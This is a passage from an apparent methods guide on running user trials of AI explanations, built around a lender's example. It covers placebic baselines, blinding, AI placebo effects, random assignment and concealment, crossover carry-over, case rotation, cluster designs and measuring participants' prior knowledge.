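Comparing the chart with the output alone doesn't separate the effect of what the chart says from the effect of being given a reason at all. People may respond to the presence of a reason without taking in its content. The usual evidence is *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), in which an experimenter in a New York library approached 120 people who were about to use a copying machine and asked to go first.

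In an experiment by Langer and colleagues, some people heard only a request to use the photocopier. Others also heard a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"), which the researchers called placebic. They counted the favour as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and as big if the experimenter had more.

| | No reason | Placebic reason | Real reason |
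|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour: share who agreed | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Big favour: share who agreed | 24% | 24% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the favour was small, but had no effect when the favour was big. Even the real reason's advantage was not statistically significant for the big favour. Langer and colleagues concluded that people follow a familiar script when little is at stake and start to think when a request would inconvenience them.

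The famous result has less evidence behind it than its reputation suggests. Each small-favour group had 15 or 16 people, so the jump from 60% to 93% is the difference between nine people and 14. A statistics blog post, *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), counted 1,514 citations of the article and searched for replications. It found a partial one by Folkes, *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984). The first study in that paper tested 82 people at copying machines and found that compliance depended on the kind of reason they heard, which suggests that at least some of them paid attention to the reason.

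Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, applied the idea to AI. They asked 30 people with a background in IT to plan a diet for an imaginary mother using a mock-up of a nutrition app. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw placebic ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm," and ten saw real ones, which described what the app calculated and how certain a recommendation was.

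Two of the ten people given no explanation agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine given placebic explanations, which had no substance, and all ten given real ones. Two people given no explanation felt they had understood how the app processed the data, compared with eight given placebic explanations and six given real ones. The difference of two people between the placebic and real groups means little.

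The app also recommended salad for lunch, which the mother disliked. Nobody in the arm without explanations chose it, while four of the ten people in each of the other arms did. Eiband and colleagues ran no significance tests because their groups were so small. An exact test on their counts shows that a split this uneven between two arms would arise by chance about 9% of the time. Eiband and colleagues recommend a placebic baseline for later studies, so that researchers can credit an effect to an explanation's content.

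If Langer and colleagues were right that people pay more attention to the reason they are given when the favour is big, placebic explanations should work best on people with nothing at stake, such as online participants reading about a stranger's loan.

### No, placebic and actionable explanations

In two papers, Shymanski, Brue and Sen at the University of Tulsa followed that recommendation with larger groups. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), they taught people two chess tactics. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), published a month later, they taught people when to start claiming Social Security, the US public pension. Claiming later brings larger monthly payments but fewer of them.

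In both studies, participants practised with feedback from an AI agent and then took a test without it. One arm received no explanations, one received placebic explanations, and one received "actionable" explanations, which contain new information a person can use in later cases. The researchers wrote all the explanations by hand.

| | Chess | Social Security |
|---|---|---|
| People in the test analysis | 70 | 189 |
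| Feedback in every arm | The recommended move after a mistake | The best claiming ages after each practice case |
| Placebic example | "This move is the most advantageous" | "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run" |
| Actionable example | "This forks the king and rook with your pawn" | This person will live long, so should file later to get larger payments |
| Test measure | Score for speed and few moves (higher is better) | Average error in years (lower is better) |
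| No explanation | 0.110 | 2.87 |
| Placebic explanation | 0.102 | 3.05 |
| Actionable explanation | 0.129 | 2.52 |

Actionable explanations beat placebic ones in both the chess test (p = 0.024) and the pension study (p = 0.0025), but their advantage over no explanation was not statistically significant in chess. In the pension study, compared with no explanation, they significantly increased the bonus people earned from accurate answers (p = 0.036) but did not significantly reduce the size of people's errors (p = 0.073).

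Participants in the arm without explanations still saw the recommended moves or the best claiming ages, so that arm corresponds to the AI's output alone. In both studies people did slightly worse with a placebic explanation than with the output alone, though neither difference was significant. This pattern is a reason to be careful about using a placebic comparator by itself. Empty text takes time to read and may distract people, so an explanation can look good in comparison partly for that reason. A lender that can run three arms should include both comparators.

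In the pension study, the researchers also tested whether the placebic arm and the arm without explanations were equivalent, meaning that their errors differed by less than a chosen margin. They used a margin of half a year and concluded that the arms were equivalent. That margin is generous, since the actionable explanations reduced error by only 0.35 years compared with no explanation.

Neither study confirmed the researchers' expectation that any explanation, even an empty one, would satisfy people more than none. Satisfaction with the practice section did not differ significantly between the arms in the chess study (p = 0.504) or the pension study (p = 0.099). In the chess study, satisfaction with the agent did not differ significantly either (p = 0.851), and people without explanations may even have been the most satisfied.

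The evidence is better for the narrower claim that people don't notice when an explanation is empty. Participants in the pension study were equally satisfied with the agent, to within half a point on a seven-point scale, whether its explanations were placebic (empty) or actionable (equivalence test, p = 0.048). Their ratings of how much the explanations had helped them showed neither a clear difference (p = 0.091) nor equivalence (p = 0.416).

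The chess result deserves less weight than the pension result. The researchers discarded test attempts that were abandoned, took more than five minutes or contained more than ten mistakes, which reduced the number of participants from 97 to 70. People who learned little from their explanations were probably more likely to make such attempts, so the remaining groups may no longer be comparable.

### Explanations unrelated to the model

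An image can also serve as a placebo explanation. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested six kinds of saliency map on 1,150 online workers. Participants studied images with the model's answers and then predicted its answers to new images, a form of forward simulation. One group saw no maps while learning, and another saw maps that highlighted the visually striking parts of each image but had nothing to do with the model.

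Participants could not easily tell that these control maps were unrelated to the model, so the maps were fairly similar to a placebo. Colin and colleagues could therefore check whether people learn about the model from a map or only look at the pictures more carefully when they are given one.

The first task used a model that told huskies from wolves largely by the background, such as snow. In the last of three rounds, people who had learned without maps correctly predicted 62.9% of its answers, and people with control maps 61.4%. Those with maps from Grad-CAM, a method that uses the model's internal signals, predicted 84.1%. The control maps should also have attracted attention, so extra attention can't explain a gap that large.

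On a second task, sorting leaves from two plant families, the group given control maps scored 80.2%, against 78.6% for the group without maps. The best real maps reached 86.3%. One of the weaker methods improved average accuracy over all three rounds by about 5% relative to no maps, but the control maps improved it by 2%, so a good part of that gain might have come from having any map at all. On a third task, with photographs of two species of fox, none of the six methods helped significantly. The control group fell to 48.5% in the last round, about ten points below the group without maps.

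Colin and colleagues take their control results to mean that a wrong explanation is worse than none, which fits two of the three tasks. The results also show that their control was not quite empty. An excuse like "Because I have to make copies" adds no information, whereas a map that highlights a fox's ear implies that the model looked at the ear, and people who believe it may learn something false. Real maps may therefore do better than the control partly because the control misleads people, and the arm without maps is needed to tell how much of the difference is due to this.

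### Deliberately wrong explanations

Some researchers want to measure the harm a false explanation does. For example, a lender could swap the bars for income and credit use in the chart its loan officers see. If the officers made the same decisions with the false chart as with the real one, they could not have been using the information in the chart. If they made worse decisions, the lender would learn how much an error in its explanation software might worsen decisions.

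False explanations do not reliably make people follow an AI. In a 2019 image-classification experiment, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust and Perceived System*, found that people underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, used plausible-sounding explanations that did not reflect the AI's reasoning. Participants judged whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, and fewer followed the AI with these explanations than with none. Perhaps a specific reason gives people more to disagree with than an empty one.

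Shymanski and colleagues consider false explanations generally unsuitable as a baseline. That seems right if the aim is to show that an explanation works, since a misleading chart is easy to beat. The lender should also use false charts only with old applications and tell participants about them afterwards.

### A strong simple alternative

An explanation can pass all these comparisons and still not be worth building. In *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) tested whether people learned more about an image classifier from two sophisticated methods than from looking at its answers.

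One study generated pictures of two imaginary animals, Peeky and Stretchy, each made of eight blocks. The animals differ in leg position, but the researchers arranged the training pictures so that the model also relied on colour and block shape. Participants had to say whether each of five attributes was relevant to the model.

The simple alternative was a five-column grid of pictures, arranged by the model's output from very certain Peekies to very certain Stretchies. Making the grid requires no explanation method. A second group saw counterfactuals, in which an animal gradually changed until the model's prediction changed. A third saw concepts that an algorithm had found in the model, each illustrated by pictures with highlighted regions.

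Sixt and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses and tests. They first ran a study with 50 people, and analysed data from 43, to check that the grid left room for improvement. It did, since only 49% of the 43 recognised that colour mattered. The main study had 240 people, and the analysis included 192.

| Share who answered correctly | Image grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
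| Leg position (relevant) | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Colour (relevant) | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape (relevant) | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background (irrelevant) | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| All five | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

Counterfactuals were not significantly better than the grid overall (p = 0.441). They helped people discover the colour bias, but more people wrongly decided that the background mattered, because it changed very slightly when the animals changed. These comparisons of single attributes were not preregistered, so they are better treated as leads for another study. People who saw concepts scored much lower than the 50% expected from guessing.

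Without the grid, the study would have compared 84.5% with 32.2% and seemed to strongly favour counterfactuals. The result for concepts doesn't mean that all explanations of that kind fail, since concepts with familiar names helped the blackjack players. But that study had no simple alternative, so we don't know whether a plain table of good moves would have helped as much.

For loan applicants, a simple alternative might be three similar past applications that the lender approved. For officers, it might be a short note from a colleague, since Doshi-Velez and Kim advise using human explanations as a baseline. The lender should design the alternative carefully, because a careless one is easy to beat. Sixt and colleagues went through several designs before settling on their grid, and they estimate that testing one new method against it would cost about £1,400.

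### Blinding

In many drug trials, neither patients nor doctors know who is taking the real drug. This precaution, called blinding, prevents their hopes from influencing the results. Complete blinding is impossible in a trial of explanations, because a person reading a bar chart knows she is reading one.

The lender doesn't need to tell a participant that other people see no chart, or that it hopes the chart will help. The consent form can truthfully say that the study is about how people read lending decisions and that some details will follow at the end. A placebic arm conceals more, because everyone then reads something that claims to explain the score, and nobody knows whether theirs is the empty version. At the end, the lender can ask participants what they thought the study was about and check whether those in one arm guessed its purpose more often.

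The staff running a trial can also influence its results. Langer and colleagues used two experimenters, a woman who didn't know the hypotheses and a man who did. More people agreed to her requests than to his. Since the two also differed in sex and presumably in manner, it's impossible to tell whether his knowledge contributed to the difference. Keeping both experimenters unaware of the hypotheses would have removed that doubt. In the loan trial, a computer can present the materials and mark multiple-choice answers, which leaves staff little opportunity to influence either.

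Written answers need to be scored, by a person or a program, without any indication of which arm they came from. The wording of an answer can reveal its arm, so removing the arm labels is not enough. In the study by Sixt and colleagues, two people read the written answers and excluded participants who had seriously misunderstood the task. One participant complained that "every image had minimally the entire animal highlighted", a comment that could only have come from the concepts arm. The lender could have an assistant replace phrases such as "the long red bar" with neutral wording before scoring. Whoever analyses the data can also work with arms labelled A and B until the analysis is final.

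### What people expect from an AI

Blinding matters because expectations can alter results, and people expect a lot from AI. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) gave people word puzzles and told some that an AI would adjust the difficulty to suit them. There was no AI, and everyone received puzzles of the same difficulty.

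In the first experiment, with 255 people in the analysis, those who believed the puzzles responded to their mistakes expected to do better than the control group, and afterwards thought they had. People who believed an AI was monitoring their pulse and facial expressions through a webcam showed neither effect clearly. In the second experiment, 75 people worked both with the imaginary webcam system and without it. They expected to solve 24.4 of 40 puzzles with it and 21.1 without. Afterwards they still rated their performance higher with it, although they had solved 61.2% of the puzzles with it and 60.8% without.

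Later studies have reproduced the expectations more easily than any benefit. According to *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do the same* (2023), people expected a sham AI to improve their performance even after reading a negative description of it. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (Von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026), 28 students used an ordinary computer mouse that they sometimes believed was AI-assisted. Expected performance rose from 3.6 to about 5.6 on a seven-point scale, but speed, accuracy, reported workload and rated usability did not change significantly. In interviews, some students still described the mouse as smoother and faster.

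Von Felten and colleagues acknowledge that results on actual performance are mixed, because some earlier studies found faster reactions. Kosch and colleagues also found that people who expected the most from the sham AI tended to gain the most with it. On balance, expectations seem to affect what people say about a system more than how well they perform with it, which supports the lender's choice of a test score as its primary outcome.

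It is another reason to avoid comparing the chart with no AI. When both arms see the model's score, both know that an AI is involved, so any expectations that come with the label should affect them equally. The chart itself may still raise participants' expectations. *The Pervasive Problem With Placebos in Psychology* argues that giving the control group something else to do is enough only if both groups expect the same improvement from what they are given.

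The lender can check for a placebo effect by asking people how many of the ten questions they expect to answer correctly. It is better to ask once they know what kind of material they will receive but before they have read it. If the lender asks after they have studied the chart, those who understood it will have good reason to expect a higher score, and the lender may mistake learning for a placebo effect.

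### Length, reading time and interface

Suppose the chart and its reading instructions take 50 seconds to study, while the page with the score alone takes 10. If the chart group does better, some of the improvement may come from the 40 extra seconds thinking about the application. The lender can give the comparison group text of similar length, keep both pages open for at least a minute, and use the same layout and number of clicks for each group. Similarly, Sixt and colleagues showed 50 images to every group.

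Small details of an interface can affect a study's results. In the chess study, the rest of the screen blurred briefly whenever the agent gave an explanation, to draw attention to it. People without explanations could therefore move faster, and speed was part of the practice score. The researchers suspect that the interruptions also annoyed people, which might explain why explanations did not make them more satisfied.

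That blur had nothing to do with the content of the explanations, so removing it would have made the comparison fairer. But length is often part of what makes an explanation good or bad. A one-sentence counterfactual is useful partly because an applicant can read it in five seconds. If the lender padded it to the length of the chart's instructions, it would be testing a worse explanation than the one it planned to use. Colin and colleagues make the same objection to studies that simplify complicated explanations before comparing them with simpler ones. They argue that if a method produces maps that are hard to read, a fair test should count that against it.

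The lender's choice depends on what it wants to claim. To show that the information in the chart helps, it should match the arms closely on reading time and appearance. To show that officers would benefit from the chart at work, it should give every officer the same total time per application and count time spent on the chart towards that total. An officer with two minutes who spends 50 seconds on the chart has only 70 seconds left for the file, and a trial without a time limit would not capture that loss.

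In either case the lender should record how long people read, but it can't fix an unequal comparison afterwards by comparing only participants who read for equally long. People who spend a minute on a score alone are probably unusually careful or unusually confused, and comparing them with ordinary readers of the chart would lose the benefit of random assignment.

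## Assigning people and cases to arms

Random assignment makes a comparison fair only if nobody can predict or influence which arm the next person joins. Before anyone enrols, the lender therefore uses a computer's random number generator to produce an allocation sequence, a list such as "chart, comparator, comparator, chart".

If the chart goes to every second officer, or to officers born on even dates, anyone who knows the rule knows the next assignment, even though the method may look as fair as random assignment. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) reject even the word "quasi-random" for such methods in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guide to medicine's current reporting standard.

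### Blocking and concealment

A separate random draw for each person usually works well in a trial with several hundred participants, but in a small trial it can leave the arms lopsided. With 20 officers, tossing a coin for each will produce a split of 13 to 7 or worse about 26% of the time.

Blocking keeps the arms close to equal in size. In blocks of four, the computer shuffles two places in the chart arm and two in the comparator arm, assigns the next four officers to them, and then shuffles again. After 20 officers each arm has ten, and if the lender has to stop early, the arms differ by at most two officers. The computer can also run separate blocks for people with high and low prior knowledge, which is called stratified randomisation.

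But blocks are partly predictable. If the first two officers in a block of four both get the chart, the next two will not. Varying the block size at random makes the next assignment harder to predict, which matters most when staff can see which arm people are in. Hopewell and colleagues cite a study of 179 unblinded trials in which small blocks were associated with staff subverting the assignments.

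Researchers hide the next assignment from whoever enrols participants, a precaution called allocation concealment. If a branch manager recruiting the officers knew that the next place was in the chart arm, he might send his sharpest officer because he wants the chart to succeed, or ask a sceptical one to come back tomorrow. The arms would then differ before anyone had seen a chart. Concealment is always possible, whereas blinding, which hides the arm after assignment, is rarely complete in a trial of explanations.

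Ideally, one person generates the sequence, a central computer stores it, and the manager learns an officer's arm only after the officer has consented and joined. A paper-based trial can use numbered, opaque, sealed envelopes, with the officer's name written on each before anyone opens it. Hopewell and colleagues report that estimated effects tend to be larger in trials with poor or unclear concealment than in those with proper concealment.

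### Where survey software goes wrong

An online trial can leave assignment to survey software, which removes the branch manager from the process but has its own problems. The survey software company Qualtrics offers an option called "Evenly Present Elements" to keep arms equal. According to a reply on its user forum, *The "Evenly Present Elements" algorithm* (2024), the software picks the arm it has shown least often and breaks ties at random.

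With two arms, this amounts to blocks of two. The first person in each pair gets a random arm and the second gets the other. Strangers taking part online can't exploit this, but a research assistant who sits with officers one at a time could predict every second assignment. For those sessions, the lender should use its own sequence with blocks of varying size.

The same option can also stop assigning people randomly for a while. Qualtrics' help page, *Randomizer*, gives the example of a researcher who adds a fourth block after 15 people have gone through the first three. The software may send the next five people to the new block. If the lender had just written to its branch customers, all five might be people who rarely use a computer. Editing the counts by hand has the same effect. A lender that must add an arm midway should reset every count to zero and compare the new arm only with people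 who joined after the reset.

A person who closes the survey after assignment and starts again can land in another arm, according to a forum thread, *Evenly present the elements under randomizer* (2023). An applicant who has studied the chart may then take the test in the comparator arm. Personal links that return people to where they left off prevent most of these switches.

The software also counts people when it shows them an arm, whether or not they finish. In *editing counts on the randomizer*, a researcher asks how to correct the counts because people in two of four conditions have left early. Correcting the counts would even out the group sizes but would not make the groups comparable again.

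Suppose 100 applicants join each arm. Whether or not they see the chart, the half who are comfortable with numbers score 8 out of 10 and the rest score 5. If the chart drives away 20 of the less comfortable people, the remaining 80 will average 6.9, compared with 6.5 in the other arm, and a useless chart will appear to help. If the lender then recruits 25 more people and a fifth of them leave for the same reason, the chart arm will be back to 100 finishers but will still average 6.9. The lender should put tedious tasks, such as the prior-knowledge test, before assignment, so that impatient people leave before joining an arm. It should also report how many people each arm lost.

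### Parallel and crossover designs

Each person sees one arm in a parallel design, and two or more arms in random order in a crossover design. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, found that just over 55% used parallel designs. Among studies of saliency maps, *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) found that 22.1% made comparisons only between different people, 22.1% only within the same person, and 47.6% made both kinds.

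A crossover needs fewer participants than a parallel trial because it compares each person with herself, which is useful when a study can recruit only a dozen dermatologists. Suppose a strong officer scores 9 with the chart and 8 without it, while a weak one scores 5 and 4. In a parallel trial, the chart's one-point effect is hard to separate from the four-point gap between the officers, because the strong one could be assigned to either arm. In a crossover, each officer contributes a difference of one point, and the gap between them cancels out.

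In a crossover trial, the effect of the first arm must be gone before the second begins, so researchers usually leave a gap, called a washout, between the two treatments. In *CONSORT 2010 statement*, a guide to reporting crossover trials, Dwan, Li and colleagues (2019) recommend the design for stable conditions and treatments with short-lived effects, such as pain relief in rheumatoid arthritis. The design is unsuitable for conditions that a treatment can cure. In a fertility trial, for example, a woman who becomes pregnant during the first treatment can't go on to the second.

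When an explanation works, its effect tends to last after people stop seeing it, which researchers call a carry-over effect. An officer who has learned from the chart that the model penalises heavy credit use will still know it when the chart is gone.

It is easy to see what carry-over does to the result. Suppose applicants score 5 without the chart and 7 with it. Half see the chart first and half see the comparator first. If those who see the chart first retain a share c of what it taught them, they will score 5 + 2c when they move to the comparator. The trial will then estimate the effect as:

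7 − average of 5 and (5 + 2c) = 2 − c

The trial measures the true effect of two points if people forget the explanation completely, but only one point if they remember all of it, so it underestimates the benefit of a memorable explanation.

How much people retain seems to depend on the explanation. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), participants who saw explanations contrasting the AI's choice with the one a person would probably have made scored 0.47 on a measure of learning, compared with 0.39 for those given one-sided explanations. *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024) found no visible learning. People classified images by themselves about as well after working with an AI and its explanations as before.

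Carry-over may also differ between audiences. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) tested people on a follow-up task after taking away an AI assistant. Those with less education kept a modest part of their gains, while the estimate for those with more education was small and not statistically significant. That experiment concerned AI help in general, but if applicants retained more from the chart than officers did, a crossover would underestimate the chart's effect more for applicants than for officers, and might find a difference between the audiences that didn't exist.

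Researchers can't reliably correct for carry-over after the study. Some used to test for it and, if they found it, discard the second half of the data. Dwan and colleagues advise against this because choosing the analysis based on that test biases the result, and because a simple crossover has too little statistical power to detect carry-over. Researchers have to argue before the study that carry-over will be negligible.

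### Remedies for carry-over

Counterbalancing, which means starting equal numbers of people in each arm, deals well with practice. If everyone does a point better the second time, both arms benefit equally. In *Enhancing Radiologist Efficiency with AI*, by contrast, three radiologists always read the scans without AI first and with it a month later, so any benefit from practice counted in the AI's favour. But counterbalancing doesn't remove carry-over, since the calculation above already assumed that equal numbers started in each arm.

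A longer washout doesn't help much either. It gives people time to forget particular cases, but what a loan officer learns from a useful explanation should last longer than a month. More participants also drop out during a long gap. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) randomly assigned 68 people to start with or without AI and switch after 28 days. Seven of the 34 who started without AI and ten of the 34 who started with it did not return.

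Another remedy is to use a different model in each condition, so that participants can't use what they learned about one to answer questions about the next. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) showed each participant four types of explanation and described the model as predicting a different disease each time. The lender could use a credit-card model and a car-loan model, varying between participants which one comes with the chart so that neither arm benefits if one model is easier.

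People can still carry over their skill at reading charts, and sometimes what they learned in the first domain. In *Transferable XAI* (2026), a study with 400 participants, explanations designed to link two domains helped people estimate the AI's output in the second. A credit-card model and a car-loan model may be similar enough for people to make the link without such explanations.

The lender could also show the explanation last. Everyone would answer the questions without the chart and then with it, so nothing learned from the chart could affect the comparator. But the comparison would then mix the effect of the chart with the effect of seeing the questions a second time. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) describes this problem in an experiment where 35 radiologists received AI help only when they reviewed the same 50 cases again. Adding a group that answers twice without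 the chart would separate the two effects, but the trial would then need a parallel arm after all.

A parallel design is usually better for a comprehension test. *Incremental XAI* (2024) gave each participant only one type of explanation because people tend to stick with their first understanding of an AI. A crossover is easier to defend when an explanation concerns only the case in front of the reader. A physician learns little about the next patient from an arrow pointing to a shadow on one X-ray, so Gaube and colleagues could reasonably give each physician arrows on half the cases.

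### Rotating cases across arms

The cases in a trial are a sample, just as the participants are. If every officer judges the same eight applications, the trial may show only that the chart helps with those eight. The chart might work well when one fact dominates the score and badly when ten facts each matter a little. If the chart arm gets easier applications than the comparison arm, the chart will look better than it is.

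The lender can deal with the second problem by rotating its cases. Suppose it wants to measure officers' decisions in four arms. It randomly divides 40 past applications into four sets of ten, and randomly assigns its officers to four groups:

| | Set A | Set B | Set C | Set D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Group 1** | No AI | Score alone | Score and placebic text | Score and chart |
| **Group 2** | Score alone | Score and placebic text | Score and chart | No AI |
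| **Group 3** | Score and placebic text | Score and chart | No AI | Score alone |
| **Group 4** | Score and chart | No AI | Score alone | Score and placebic text |

Every officer works in all four arms, every set appears in all four arms, and nobody sees the same application twice. The computer should shuffle the order of the sets for each officer. If everyone worked through the sets from A to D, three of the four groups would see the score alone immediately after working without AI. Rotation doesn't prevent carry-over, because an officer who starts with the chart will take what she learns into the other sets.

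The applications within each set also need shuffling, because a run of early mistakes may put people off a model. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, tested this with 713 people, who checked boxes that an imaginary AI had drawn around blurred faces. In their first study the AI was right 60% of the time overall for everyone, but halfway through its accuracy rose from 40% to 80% for some people and fell from 80% to 40% for others. The order had only a small effect on how far people agreed with the AI. Shuffling is still worthwhile, because it takes almost no effort and this result may not carry over to bad loan decisions, which are harder to spot than misplaced boxes.

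*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* analyses two versions of an experiment. In one, 107 radiologists each read 60 cases, 15 in each of four conditions. In the other, 33 radiologists each read all 60 cases in all four conditions, making 240 diagnoses in sessions two weeks apart. The second version lets researchers compare the same person's diagnoses of the same case across conditions, but it requires four times as many diagnoses from each participant and relies on them forgetting the images between sessions.

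In a multi-reader multi-case design, many readers judge many cases. Every reader judges every case if the design is fully crossed, but only some of the cases if it is split. For example, *A multicenter study of artificial intelligence-aided software* divided 480 patients' prostate scans among 16 readers, who judged 30 each. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* explains that the results can apply to other doctors and patients only if the readers and cases are representative and the analysis allows for variation in both.

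Extra cases can't fully make up for a shortage of readers. In *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, Hillis and Schartz (2018) use the example of comparing two kinds of scan for detecting a tear in the aorta. With six readers the study would need 170 cases, and with five it would need 213, but with three even 2,000 would not be enough. They recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, for drawing conclusions about readers in general. A shortage of cases is just as limiting. The dermatology study of concept explanations used only ten images, so a different ten might have changed its results.

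### Sixteen prescriptions by 86 doctors

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, rotated cases in a study of 86 intensive-care doctors with a median of 11 years' experience. The doctors read on-screen records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, they set hourly doses of intravenous fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure.

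Each doctor wrote 16 prescriptions. The first four were practice and the same for everyone. The other 12 were for patients from a pool of 24, and each doctor worked in all four arms, with different patients in each. Half the doctors saw a given patient in one arm and the other half in a different arm, so the researchers could compare prescriptions without mistaking the effect of a sicker patient for an effect of the advice. They also varied the order of the patients to balance out the effects of learning.

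Doctors disagree about the correct treatment for sepsis, so Nagendran and colleagues measured how far each arm moved the prescriptions away from those of doctors without advice:

| Arm | Extra information | Shift in fluid, ml per hour | Shift in vasopressor, mcg per kg per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | None | Baseline | Baseline |
| Peer doses | The spread of doses other doctors had given to similar patients | 70 (p = 0.872) | 0.04 (p = 0.201) |
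| AI advice | The AI's suggested doses | 90 (p = 0.002) | 0.05 (p = 0.010) |
| AI advice with explanation | The suggested doses and the five most important features | 85 (p = 0.007) | 0.05 (p = 0.002) |

The AI's advice changed what doctors prescribed, but adding the explanation did not change it further. Comparing advice plus explanation only with no advice would have hidden this. The researchers measured the size of each shift regardless of direction, so chance alone would produce a shift above zero. This may be why the shift of 70 ml an hour from peer doses was far from significant.

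The result for fluid is also better supported than the one for vasopressors. *Impact of XAI dose suggestions on the prescriptions of ICU doctors* (Nagendran, Gordon and Faisal, 2022), an abstract covering 85 doctors, reported that AI advice significantly affected doses of fluid but not of vasopressors. It too found that the explanation added nothing.

Carry-over might have hidden a small effect. A doctor who found one explanation convincing could have trusted the AI more when it later gave doses without explanations, which would make the two AI arms look alike. Some doctors said the features in the explanations seemed physiologically implausible, so distrust could have carried over in the same way.

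Afterwards the doctors rated how useful the explanations had been on a scale from 1 to 5. Doctors in training gave an average of 2.22 and senior doctors 1.97. These ratings did not correlate with how closely they had followed the AI's explained doses. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that self-reports are a doubtful way to evaluate explanations with clinical experts. The ratings are a poor guide to influence, but they could still track benefit. A doctor might find an explanation useful because it helped her reject a bad suggestion, and her dose would then be far from the AI's. Testing this would require cases with a known right answer.

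In a later study, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, the same group had 19 intensive-care doctors prescribe before and after seeing safe or unsafe AI advice with explanations. This measures how much each doctor's prescription changes for the same patient, although some of the change may come from considering the case a second time.

### Randomising whole branches

All these designs assume that one participant's arm doesn't affect another participant. That is reasonable for strangers in an online survey, but not for loan officers who use the chart for two months and talk to each other at work. An officer with the chart may tell a colleague without it that the model penalises anyone using more than 80% of their credit. If the chart improves decisions by four percentage points and a quarter of the comparison group gets the full benefit this way, the measured gain will be only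 three points.

The lender can avoid this by randomly assigning whole branches, so that everyone in a branch works in the same arm. Researchers call this a cluster design. A hospital might do the same with clinics or ward teams. It should enrol the staff before anyone learns which arm their clinic is in, or the assignment could affect who agrees to take part.

Cluster designs need more people, because officers in one branch share a manager, training and customers. A hundred officers in ten branches provide less information than a hundred unconnected officers. The number of branches matters most. With one branch in each arm, the lender couldn't tell the effect of the chart from any other difference between the two branches. If officers spend only an hour on the trial and can't discuss it with each other, randomising them individually is better.

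Branches can also switch arms partway through. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* (2025) explains that this can recover much of the statistical power lost by randomising groups. Switching also brings back carry-over if the same people take part in both periods, as loan officers would. Most of a branch's applicants, though, will be different from one month to the next. The lender could therefore have each branch send refusal letters with the chart one month and without it the next, in random order, and test new applicants each time.

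## Measuring and controlling prior knowledge and technical skill

Some of the lender's applicants will understand credit scoring before they see any chart. If a computer assigns participants at random, each arm will on average get the same proportion of these people, so the lender can estimate the chart's average effect on its participants without bias, even if it measures nobody's prior knowledge.

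Differences in prior knowledge add noise to scores. When scores range from 2 to 10 for reasons unrelated to the explanation, a one-point effect is hard to see. Prior knowledge can also change the size of the effect. In a loan-approval experiment reported in *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), which surveyed people's AI literacy before the task, explanations influenced novices' trust the most. That isn't necessarily good for novices, who tend to rely on AI too much because they can't detect its errors, according to *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of user studies.

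Finally, prior knowledge confounds comparisons between audiences, because nobody is randomly assigned to be a loan officer.

Many studies don't collect the information needed to account for participants' technical background. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 220 papers on user studies from 2012 to July 2022. Of the 152 that presented their participants as lay users, 107 gave no sign that the researchers had asked about technical background. Most of those 107 still drew conclusions about users or people in general.

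### What to measure before assignment

For the loan trial, a short questionnaire could cover five things:

| What to measure | Example question |
|---|---|
| Domain knowledge | Which usually worries a lender more: a missed payment or a recent change of address? |
| AI knowledge | A model gives higher scores to people with longer phone contracts. Does this show that signing a longer contract makes someone a safer borrower? |
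| Numeracy | A lender turns down 15% of 400 applicants. How many people is that? |
| Graph reading | A chart compares each month's rainfall with the yearly average. What does a bar to the left of zero mean? |
| Experience with similar tools | How often in the past year have you used an app that shows what affects your credit score? |

The graph question is about rainfall so that participants don't learn anything about the lender's model from it. Some of these skills have established tests. Galesic and Garcia-Retamero's Graph Literacy Scale (2011) has 13 questions on reading values from a chart, comparing them and projecting beyond them. A later short version has four. The Berlin Numeracy Test has four questions about probabilities and proportions.

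A validated test can still measure the wrong thing. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, point out that one test of generative AI knowledge includes questions on tokenisation, the splitting of text into small units for a language model. Teachers may get these wrong because they don't know the term, even if they use AI sensibly in class. Knowledge of tokenisation wouldn't help anyone read the lender's chart either, so the lender would probably learn more from four questions about bar charts than from forty about AI.

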